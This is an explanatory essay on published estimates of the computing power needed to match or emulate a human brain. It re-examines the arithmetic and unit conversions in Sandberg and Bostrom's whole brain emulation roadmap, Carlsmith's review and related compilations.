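# Compilations of brain compute estimates and how their central values were chosen

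## What a brain compute estimate measures, and who has collected them

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of the computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Most are given in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), a measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page from a research project on the future of AI, puts the range of published estimates at 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, so the highest is ten thousand trillion times the lowest. People who need a number for a further calculation still tend to use one near 10^15. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10^15 from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16.

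Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the authors were not all estimating the same thing.

### Neurons, spikes and operations

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to its ends, which meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of this effect as one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons. Most brain compute estimates count one kind of event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse, which Carlsmith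 calls a "spike through synapse".

The usual count of about 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with so small a sample, the average for the wider population could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, gives an average between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose group did the later study, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute hardly matters for estimates of computing power, since the lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 1.6. The number of synapses is a bigger source of uncertainty. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* uses about 2 × 10^14 for the whole brain, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives 10^14 to 10^15 for the cortex (the brain's outer layer) alone.

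In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle took 10^15 synapses, assumed that each handles about ten impulses a second, and multiplied to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. Converting this to FLOP/s requires choosing how many floating point operations (FLOP) one spike through a synapse is worth. A floating point number is a set of digits multiplied by a power of some base, as in scientific notation, and a floating point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of them. If a spike through a synapse is worth one FLOP, Merkle's estimate becomes 10^16 FLOP/s, and if it is worth a hundred, the estimate becomes 10^18. Counting cells or synapses can't determine which value to use. As Carlsmith stresses, the conversion assumes only that enough arithmetic could do the brain's work, not that the brain itself does floating point arithmetic.

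The world's fastest computer in June 2008 ran at 10^15 FLOP/s. It cost about $100 million, according to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2020, a V100, a processor common in AI work, ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so ten of them reached the same nominal rate for about $100,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. These comparisons are loose because a processor's rate depends on how many digits each number carries, which "FLOP/s" does not specify.

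Memory and communication can also limit a computer, not just arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are always adequate. This isolates the quantity he wants to estimate, but readers can't tell from his figures which actual computers could do a brain's work.

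### Emulating a brain

The most demanding question an author can ask is what it would take to reproduce the brain's inner workings. Sandberg and Bostrom call this emulation. A simulation, in their usage, mimics outward results, whereas an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. They put the difference formally. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f and some inputs I, and suppose a rule g turns that state into outputs O:

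x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs, from nearly the same starting state, give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states.

If applied strictly, this definition probably rules out brains, because they are very plausibly chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser test, in which the model's errors only have to stay below the level of the brain's own noise.

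How much computing an emulation needs depends on how much detail it has to include. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the bits in the computer's memory and the way it processes them, but ignores the electronics underneath, because the logic does not depend on the exact currents. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a similar cut-off, a scale below which the details stop mattering. It might lie at the synapse, so that a simple rule for each synapse's effect could stand in for its chemistry, or it might lie much lower. If there is no cut-off, as in turbulent fluids, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates vary greatly with the level of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules.

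As of Carlsmith's 2020 review, researchers had not found the cut-off by experiment, even in very small animals. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

### Matching what a brain can do

Carlsmith uses a less demanding standard, task performance, which he judges by inputs and outputs alone. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, about as well as the average peer reviewer. A machine that did these things would meet the standard even if it used methods that no brain uses. The standard doesn't require consciousness or personal identity, at least if these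 involve more than turning inputs into outputs.

He looks for a number of FLOP/s that is enough for any task a typical human brain can perform. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He sees an under 10 percent chance that the tasks require more than 10^21.

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why an amount of compute can be enough to match the brain without being the minimum. Someone wants to build a bridge over the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. Only one such bridge already exists, and it stands for the brain. If it is made of brick, they can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 will do. If it is made of steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. Either way, they learn that some number is enough, but not how many bricks a more economical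 design would save, because they have studied only one bridge and have no theory of how efficient bridges can be.

Two estimates in a compilation can therefore differ by a factor of a thousand and both be right. Showing that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough does not refute the claim that 10^18 is enough. A high figure conflicts with a low one only if its author means that nothing less would work, and Carlsmith notes that this is generally much harder to show.

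There may be exceptions. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to perform at least some tasks using methods that are close to the most efficient possible and that take up most of its resources. For those tasks, the amount of compute the brain uses would be close to the true minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, so for now it is only a reason for caution about very low estimates.

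### What would be "equivalent"

Many authors instead ask how many FLOP/s the brain is equivalent to, as though it had a rating like a processor's. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, similarly defines the brain's computational power as the number of operations per unit time that a typical adult brain performs. This definition requires the brain to perform countable operations but doesn't specify what kind.

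Asking how many FLOP/s a brain is equivalent to is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. The question has no answer until the person asking it says what they want to know. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "equivalent" into four groups. It might refer to the FLOP/s required to perform the brain's tasks by any means, which researchers cannot learn directly from studying one existing brain. It might refer to the FLOP/s required to perform them in a brain-like way, but any standard of "brain-like" that yields a single number looks arbitrary. It might cover only systems that engineers or training processes could realistically find, which raises further questions about how people create AI systems. Or it might rest on some analogy between brains and manufactured computers, but Carlsmith thinks such analogies either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise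 problems of their own.

People can still use a conventional figure, as long as they treat it as a convention. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, measures the computing power of civilisations in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s each. It says that the question of how much a brain computes "has no canonical answer", and denies that 10^16 FLOP/s of digital computing would literally reproduce a mind.

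The compilations mix answers to all of these questions. The AI Impacts page lists estimates of up to 10^25 FLOP/s for emulating a brain alongside the engineer Eric Drexler's conclusion that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's "basic functional capacity". Both could be true, since they answer different questions, but that difference doesn't explain the whole spread. Carlsmith looked at nine authors who used the same simple method, counting spikes through synapses, and their results ran from about 10^12 to 10^17 FLOP/s, mainly because they assumed different synapse counts and firing rates.

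### The compilations and their purposes

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop held in Oxford the year before. It contains two tables of processing requirements: the level table, which gives their own figures for emulating a brain at each level of detail, and the appendix table, which lists other people's estimates. They compared each requirement with the trend in computer prices to find the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power for brain emulation. They say rough numbers are good enough for this purpose. On the trends they used, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by only about five years. The same error is far more serious when estimating how many digital minds the world's computers could run, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* does, because a tenfold error in the brain figure causes a tenfold error in the answer.

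The next compilation comes from nanorobotics rather than forecasting. *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2012) estimates how much data a fleet of hypothetical medical robots would have to handle while recording the electrical activity of every neuron in a living brain. It lists earlier estimates in bits per second, the unit needed for the robots' data rate, then calculates its own rate.

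AI Impacts made its collection in 2015, as part of its work on when computers might match people. It later added Drexler's 2019 conclusion, but says it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It also warns that it has not checked the older estimates and that some do not look credible even on the surface. The page now gives a range but no average. An earlier version evidently gave one, because *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a median of 10^18 for the collection, a thousand times the figure in common use.

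Carlsmith wrote his literature review in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI systems might do what people do. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier forecast when affordable hardware would equal a brain. But hardware also needs software, and in modern AI the software comes from training, which can use far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used his brain figure as an input to a larger calculation of when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system.

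These four collections are less independent than their different purposes suggest. Martins and colleagues adapted part of their list from the appendix table in the 2008 roadmap, AI Impacts reproduced that table, and Carlsmith drew on both the roadmap and the nanorobot paper and added estimates he found himself. An error in the 2008 table could therefore be repeated in every later list, and an estimate that appears in all four has not been checked four separate times.

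## The roadmap's table of emulation levels

Because nobody knew in 2008 how much detail a brain emulation would need, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the required computing power separately for different levels of detail instead of giving one figure. They listed eleven levels, from a model without neurons to one that follows quantum interactions between molecules, and gave estimates for eight of them. The highest estimate is 10^28 times the lowest, a much wider spread than AI Impacts found across all published estimates.

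### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala introduced the scheme at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. Higher levels are more detailed. A level 1 model consists of perhaps a few hundred modules that process information much as a classic AI program does. At level 2, the modules are brain regions, connected according to a map common to the whole species. Level 3 models groups of neurons by their average activity over time, without individual spikes.

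Spikes appear at level 4, the spiking neural network. The simplest such models, called integrate-and-fire, add up the signals reaching a neuron and produce a spike when the total passes a threshold. Each synapse also has a state that changes over time. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides every neuron into many short compartments and calculates the voltages, currents and ion concentrations in each. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it quite possible that a neuron's branches do some computing of their own, which a model that treats the neuron as a single point would miss.

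The next four levels add chemistry. Level 6 tracks the concentrations of metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use up) and neurotransmitters, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity. Level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins joined together, and level 9 adds their positions inside the cell. Level 10 tracks single molecules, and level 11 tracks the quantum interactions in and between them.

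Coarse models take little computing to run but are hard to design, because their builder has to know what each part of the brain computes. Fine models require less of this knowledge, since the basic mechanics of molecules is well understood, but they take far more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom leave the processing needs of levels 1 and 2 as question marks. They also give no FLOP/s figure for level 11, where they suspect the main obstacle might be quantum limits on scanning a brain rather than the hardware to run the model.

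A modeller can stop at one of these levels only if the details below it don't matter. Processes that differ enough in size, speed or energy can become independent of each other, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. In a laser, for example, atoms interact with a rapidly oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can predict how the different patterns of light grow and decay without following the atoms.

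Besides the synapse, Sandberg and Bostrom saw a possible break between single molecules and concentrations, which would let a modeller use ordinary chemical reaction equations instead of tracking each molecule. Those equations may fail at synapses, where tiny compartments hold so few molecules that random fluctuations can destabilise chemical networks that would be stable in a larger volume. They thought synapses probably stay reliable because their molecules form complexes or because membranes constrain them, in which case a model might need only the statistics of the complexes. They considered a break above the single neuron, at small columns of cells in the cortex, "perhaps less likely".

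Experiments had already shown that stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This counts against models that average over large groups of neurons, at least when a single cell can change the outcome, but it doesn't rule out scale separation.

### From levels to FLOP/s

The level table turns each level into a processing requirement with one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of entities × operations per entity per time step × time steps per second

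An entity is anything the model has to keep updating, such as a connection, a compartment or a molecule. These are the table's main rows, with a last column for checking the multiplication.

| Level | Entities | Operations per entity | Steps per second | Printed FLOP/s | Multiplied out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, neuron populations | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 4, spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 10^19 |
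| 5, electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments × 10 state variables = 10^16 | 10^3 "per ms per compartment" | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^21, 10^22 or 10^23 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^16 compartments × 10^2 metabolites = 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

The level 3 row is correct. It divides the brain into 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each, with 10^13 connections between them. One operation per connection, a hundred times a second, gives 10^15 FLOP/s.

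The level 4 row's printed figure of 10^18 FLOP/s doesn't match its inputs. Ten operations for each of 10^15 connections, a thousand times a second, comes to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times as much. Carlsmith also remarks in an endnote that the 10^18 seems inconsistent with the method in the rest of the table. Dividing any one of the three inputs by ten would give the printed figure, but the table doesn't show which one Sandberg and Bostrom intended to be smaller. They may have meant 10^14 connections, which is within the range other authors use. They are unlikely to have meant a hundred steps a second, because elsewhere they argue that an emulation should probably have a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of spikes. Even the table's thousand steps a second is near the coarse end of that range.

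A larger question about level 4 is why every connection should need updating at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom's chapter on neural simulation contains a different formula, taken from a 2007 review of simulation software, for the cost of simulating one second of a spiking network:

cost = c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a time step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron takes c_U operations at every time step, while a synapse takes c_P operations only when a spike arrives. The roadmap's example values are one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^11 neurons, there are 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. If each update and each spike took ten operations, the total would be 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

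Sandberg and Bostrom don't use the formula to calculate a total for the brain, and ten operations is only an illustrative figure. The resulting total is about 500 times lower than the one from multiplying out the level 4 row, even though the neurons are updated ten times as often. Nearly all of the difference comes from updating synapses between spikes. The higher figure is right if a synapse's state keeps changing between spikes in ways that a program can't work out when the next spike arrives. Otherwise, most of the updates are unnecessary.

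Level 5 has a problem with units. The figure of 10^3 operations evidently comes from a 2004 comparison of neuron models by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. He estimated that simulating one millisecond of activity takes 5 operations in a basic integrate-and-fire model, 13 in a model of his own, and 1,200 in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the currents through a neuron's ion channels. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that each compartment takes roughly as many operations as one of his whole neurons.

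Each compartment needs 10^3 floating-point operations per millisecond, or 10^6 per second, so 10^15 compartments should need 10^21 FLOP/s. The table instead multiplies the 10^3 by 10^4 steps a second, which gives 10^22 FLOP/s and would be correct if each 0.1-millisecond step took 10^3 operations. The level 6 row multiplies by the number of state variables rather than the number of compartments, and the same method at level 5 would give 10^23 FLOP/s. The appendix table lists only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for almost the same model.

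A simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe offers a rough check on the level 5 row. In 2006 a team used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to run 22 million Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with 11 billion synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the machine's nominal capacity, 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, by the number of synapses to get 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse. But the machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so running in real time would have required about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse. At that rate, a brain with 10^15 synapses would need about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is between the row's two lower readings. The check is rough because the model had six compartments per neuron, while the level table assumes 10,000, and because a computer's nominal capacity overstates the arithmetic it does.

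The factors for level 6 multiply to the printed total, but the number of compartments is ten times that of level 5, and the table doesn't explain the increase. The new number, 10^16, is also the total number of state variables in the level 5 row, so Sandberg and Bostrom may have copied the wrong figure. With 10^15 compartments, level 6 would come to 10^24 FLOP/s. Levels 7, 8 and 9, printed as 10^26, 10^27 and 10^30, use the same 10^16 compartments and would also fall by a factor of ten.

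Level 10 requires thirteen orders of magnitude more compute than level 9, and shorter time steps account for nine of them. A model of single molecules has to advance by about a femtosecond at a time, which means 10^15 steps per simulated second, compared with a million at level 9. The number of molecules accounts for the other four orders of magnitude.

These errors are small compared with the range of the whole table. They matter more when someone takes a single row as an estimate. This is most likely with level 4, because 10^18 FLOP/s is easy to quote as the compute needed to simulate the brain's neurons and their spikes. The printed figure is ten times too low by the table's own method, but it may be far too high if synapses need updating only when spikes arrive.

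### Why rough numbers were good enough

Sandberg and Bostrom called their inputs "quite debatable" but accepted them because a tenfold error moves their forecast dates by only about five years. That figure is based on how quickly processing power per dollar grew, which was tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary commercial machines.

Correcting the level 4 slip changes the forecast only slightly. The table uses the printed 10^18 FLOP/s to date level 4 to 2019 on the supercomputer trend and 2042 on the commodity trend. At 10^19 FLOP/s, the dates become about 2023 and 2048. These shifts of about four and six years are small compared with the 23 years between the table's two dates.

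But the argument covers only a tenfold error, and the uncertainty about which level is needed is much larger. Moving from level 4 to level 6 shifts the date from 2019 to 2044 on the supercomputer trend and from 2042 to 2087 on the slower commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. Their date for level 5 is 2033 on the supercomputer trend but 2068 on the commodity trend. On the commodity trend, the conclusion holds only if someone spends $1 billion rather than $1 million, which brings the date forward 19 years to 2049.

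The supercomputer dates also appear to assume the wrong starting price. The table gives 2008 as the year $1 million would buy enough computing power for level 3, but a footnote cites Roadrunner, the $100 million supercomputer at Los Alamos that had just passed 10^15 FLOP/s. At the roadmap's own rate of improvement, a hundredfold fall in price would take a little over seven years, so every date in that column is probably about seven years too early. This changes the forecast more than the slip at level 4 does, but it doesn't affect the FLOP/s figures. Sandberg later used the same levels and processing requirements in a 2014 Future of Humanity Institute simulation of arrival dates.

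The roadmap also predicts that processing will be a harder problem than storage. Its separate table of memory needs gives 8,000 terabytes for level 4 and 10,000 for level 5, while the printed processing requirement rises by a factor of 10,000. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) instead finds that the main bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors. If so, even a correct FLOP/s figure would be a poor guide to when a machine could run an emulation.

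### The poll at the Oxford workshop

The level table doesn't specify which row to use. Sandberg and Bostrom came closest to answering that question with an informal poll at the workshop on 26 and 27 May 2007. The workshop's announcement, Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), lists computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology among the invited experts' fields.

Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including Ralph Merkle, whose 1989 calculation appears in the previous section, and Robert Freitas, who later co-authored the nanorobot paper. Four of the participants (Merkle, Freitas, Fiala and Eugene Leitl) also have their own estimates in the appendix table, so the poll is not fully independent of the roadmap's other figures.

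The economist Robin Hanson also attended, and described the meeting in *Scientists as Parrots*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He counted about a dozen attendees, most of them scientists who scan or model brains, and found them mostly excited and optimistic about the prospects. When someone asked whether they would produce a joint statement on feasibility and the rate of progress, they worried about their funding, because they usually described their research to funding agencies in other terms and expected a bad reaction to the phrase "whole brain emulation". The informal poll therefore seems to be the only record of the group's overall view.

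Sandberg and Bostrom describe a poll on how much detail an emulation would require. The consensus appeared to be somewhere from level 4 to level 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought an emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that fully accounting for the effects of ion channels, proteins and random synaptic transmission would probably take level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom don't report how many people answered.

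The participants chose emulation levels rather than FLOP/s figures, so Carlsmith uses the level table to convert their consensus into a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The table's errors carry over into this range. Multiplying out the level 4 row raises the lower end to 10^19, and using level 5's number of compartments for level 6 lowers the upper end to 10^24.

He also warns that strong selection effects probably shaped who attended. The announcement described brain emulation as a well-defined goal, apparently achievable by extrapolating current technology, and people who thought it hopeless had little reason to attend a two-day discussion of its milestones. An organiser replied to Hanson's post that the aim had been to improve projections, not to promote the field, but a dozen invited guests are still not a fair sample of neuroscientists. The direction of any bias in their answers is less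 clear. Optimists about emulation might favour coarse levels, which would make it possible sooner, while people who build detailed brain models for a living might favour fine ones.

The bottom of the consensus range is a hundred times higher than 10^16 FLOP/s, the top of the range that most later work uses. Part of the reason is that the participants were answering a harder question than Carlsmith's. Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for success include an "individual brain emulation", which has to keep most of a particular person's memories and skills and resemble that person's brain more than anyone else's. A machine that only has to match human task performance does not have to meet these requirements. Sandberg and Bostrom were also mainly interested in the first successful emulation, which might include considerable unnecessary detail because its builders would not yet know what they could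 leave out. The poll is therefore weak evidence that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little for task performance, and better evidence that the specialists polled did not expect it to be enough to reproduce an individual brain.

Later work has not settled which level is right. In 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation announced a review that would bring back some of the 2007 participants, in preparation for an "updated and corrected roadmap". Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved. They propose measuring the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual worms, fish and flies, and testing which details a model can omit.

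The level table gives 10^15 FLOP/s only for level 3, where the model averages out the spikes that most other estimates count. At most two people at the workshop seem to have thought a model this coarse might be enough. Anyone who cites the roadmap for 10^15 FLOP/s as the compute needed to emulate a brain is using the figure for a level that most of the workshop's experts rejected.

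## The roadmap's table of other authors' estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom list other people's estimates in an appendix table, separate from their own. Thirteen of its 18 rows give a processing rate, and the other five give only an estimate of how much information a brain stores. The table includes both ends of the range that AI Impacts gives for published estimates, 10^12 and 10^28 FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not necessarily endorse the estimates in their table. One memory row gives 10^8432 bits, from a 2003 journal article that treats memories as relations between neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom point out in a footnote that this far exceeds the physical limit on how much information matter can hold. The other four memory rows run from about 10^9 bits, which T. K. Landauer inferred from psychological experiments, to 10^20 bits, John von Neumann's figure for storing every nerve impulse of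 a lifetime.

The processing estimates come from different kinds of publication. The philosopher Paul Thagard gave his in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), an article in *Philosophy of Science*. Ralph Merkle published both of his in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), a short piece for a nanotechnology newsletter. The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) gave his in the *Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*. Kurzweil's comes from a popular book and Freitas's from *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. The roadmap cites web pages for Fiala, Malickas and Seitz. It also cites Moravec, a 2005 estimate by Dix and a 1998 estimate by Bostrom himself, and the last row has no named author.

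### The thirteen processing rows

The rows below follow the appendix table but are grouped by unit. The last column shows the product of the stated assumptions, which are taken from the original text for Tuszynski, Thagard and Merkle.

| Unit | Source | Assumptions | Printed figure | Multiplied out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | Tuszynski | States of protein pairs in microtubules count as bits and switch in nanoseconds | 10^28 | 10^28 |
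| FLOP/s | Thagard | Up to 10^17 protein molecules act as computing elements | 10^23 | 10^26, with no rate |
| FLOP/s | No author | 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments each, 1,200 operations per compartment | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18, or 1.2 × 10^21 if the 1,200 operations cover one millisecond |
| FLOP/s | Kurzweil | 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |
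| Operations/s | Bostrom | 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 Hz, 5 bits per signal | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^17 bits/s |
| Operations/s | Merkle, energy | Energy needed to pass a spike along an axon | 2 × 10^15 (10^13 to 10^16) | At most 2 × 10^15 |
| Operations/s | Merkle, retina | Scaled up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synaptic operations/s | Malickas | 10^11 neurons, 100 to 10,000 synapses each, 100 to 1,000 Hz | 10^15 to 10^18 | 10^15 to 10^18 |
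| Synaptic operations/s | Dix | 10^10 neurons, 10,000 operations per cycle, 100 Hz | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Synaptic operations/s | Seitz | 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 shared synapses each, 40 Hz | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 1.6 × 10^17 |
| MIPS | Moravec | Scaled up from the retina | 10^8 | Too few factors given |
| Bits/s | Freitas | 10^10 neurons, 1,000 synapses each, 10 Hz | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Terabytes/s | Fiala | 10^14 synapses, 16 bytes each, updated every 10 ms | 256,000 | 160,000 |

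Two of the mismatches are small. Bostrom's inputs multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which the roadmap gives as 10^17. Fiala's multiply to 160,000 terabytes a second, but the roadmap gives 256,000. A count of 1.6 × 10^14 synapses would give exactly 256,000 and would also fit the row's memory entry of 2 × 10^16 bits, so Sandberg and Bostrom probably rounded Fiala's synapse count after multiplying.

Moravec's row contains a remark that doesn't match its printed total, that his method "produces 1,000 MIPS neurons". MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, so 10^11 neurons at 1,000 MIPS each would total 10^14 MIPS, a million times the printed figure. If the printed total is right, each neuron performs 1,000 instructions per second, and the "millions" in the remark is a mistake.

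### Six units in one column

According to the table's caption, Sandberg and Bostrom converted the units into FLOP/s wherever possible. Only four of the thirteen rows are in FLOP/s. Two of those are Thagard's own figure and Kurzweil's, both of which Thagard gives in "calculations per second" and the roadmap relabels as FLOP/s.

The column can be read as one scale only if every unit in it counts as one FLOP, including a computer instruction, a bit and the arrival of a spike at a synapse. Merkle, whose estimates fill two of the rows, had already warned against this kind of comparison. He thought neither instructions nor floating point operations suited the brain, and proposed counting synapse operations or the total distance all nerve impulses travel per second.

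An operation in his energy row is a spike travelling one millimetre. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and the spike jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle treats a gap and the insulated stretch beside it as a capacitor of 9 × 10^-13 farads, charged to 0.11 volts, which each passing spike discharges. The energy lost per jump is

½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

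Merkle puts the brain's power use at about 25 watts and assumes that 10 of them go to useful computation, which limits the brain to at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second. The appendix table lists this upper limit as if it were an ordinary estimate. The bracketed range beside it, 10^13 to 10^16, is Merkle's overall conclusion from three methods, not the range of the energy method. His third figure, 10^16 synapse operations per second, comes from counting synapses and has no row of its own.

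Converting jumps into synapse operations requires another assumption. Merkle reasons that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which gives a signal time to cross at most 100 synapses in a row at a millisecond each. If the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, it crosses one synapse per millimetre, and a jump counts as one synapse operation. This includes only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another. A spike also travels down the branches of its axon and reaches thousands of synapses in parallel, so a millimetre of axon could serve far more than one synapse. The upper limit on jumps is therefore not a secure upper limit on synapse operations.

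In the retina row, an operation is an analog addition, the sum of two continuously varying signals. Merkle says these additions seem "intuitively more powerful" than synapse operations, so it is unsurprising that the brain does fewer of them. If both of his rows described the same brain running at its energy ceiling, one addition would be equivalent to between 20 and 2,000 jumps. Some of the apparent disagreement between his two methods may therefore be only a difference in units.

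For Moravec's row, the roadmap has evidence on the exchange rate. In their next appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom compare the MIPS and FLOP/s ratings of historical computers. The logarithms of the two ratings correlate at 0.79, and FLOP/s rise roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.89. But the constant in this relationship varies by at least two orders of magnitude from computer to computer. For their own forecasts they take 0.8 as a safe power, and their cost formula implies

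millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.8.

At 10^8 MIPS this gives about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With a power of 1, which is close to their more reliable fits for separate five-year periods, it gives 2 × 10^14. The choice of power alone changes Moravec's estimate by a factor of 40, and the hundredfold spread in the constant adds further uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly left the row in MIPS, so comparing it with the others as 10^14 FLOP/s requires a conversion that they avoided.

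Bits are even harder to convert. Freitas counts the arrival of a spike as one bit, and Bostrom counts it as five. At one FLOP per bit, Bostrom's spikes would take five times as much arithmetic as Freitas's, but the amount of information in a signal does not determine how much arithmetic a computer needs to process it. The appendix gives theoretical results for how many bits a synapse can store, ranging from 0.25 to 5, but no comparable evidence on how many FLOP a spike through a synapse is worth, which the conversion requires.

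Fiala's row gives the traffic between memory and processor. His assumptions amount to 10^16 synapse updates a second, each involving 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The row gives no basis for choosing how to convert this to FLOP/s. Counting one operation per update gives 10^16, one per byte gives 1.6 × 10^17, and one per bit gives 1.3 × 10^18.

Sandberg and Bostrom also tagged most rows of the appendix table with an emulation level, but the rows are still hard to compare with the level table. They put Tuszynski at level 10, where the level table gives 10^43 FLOP/s, 15 orders of magnitude more than his row. Thagard is at level 8, where the level table gives 10^27. The estimates differ because the level table counts the operations needed to simulate the molecules, which at level 10 is a thousand per molecule every femtosecond. Tuszynski and Thagard instead treat the molecules as the computer and count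 one operation each time a molecule acts. At level 5, Bostrom's estimate is 10^17 and the level table's is 10^22, because his row counts signals at synapses and leaves out the currents inside the neuron.

### Microtubules and proteins

Microtubules are thin protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Tuszynski calculates that one microtubule can represent about 100 kilobytes through the states of its proteins, and that all the microtubules in one neuron can represent about a gigabyte. Multiplying by ten billion neurons gives 10^19 bytes for the brain. The states change on a scale of nanoseconds, or about 10^9 times a second, so the total is 10^28 changes a second, which he calls "flops".

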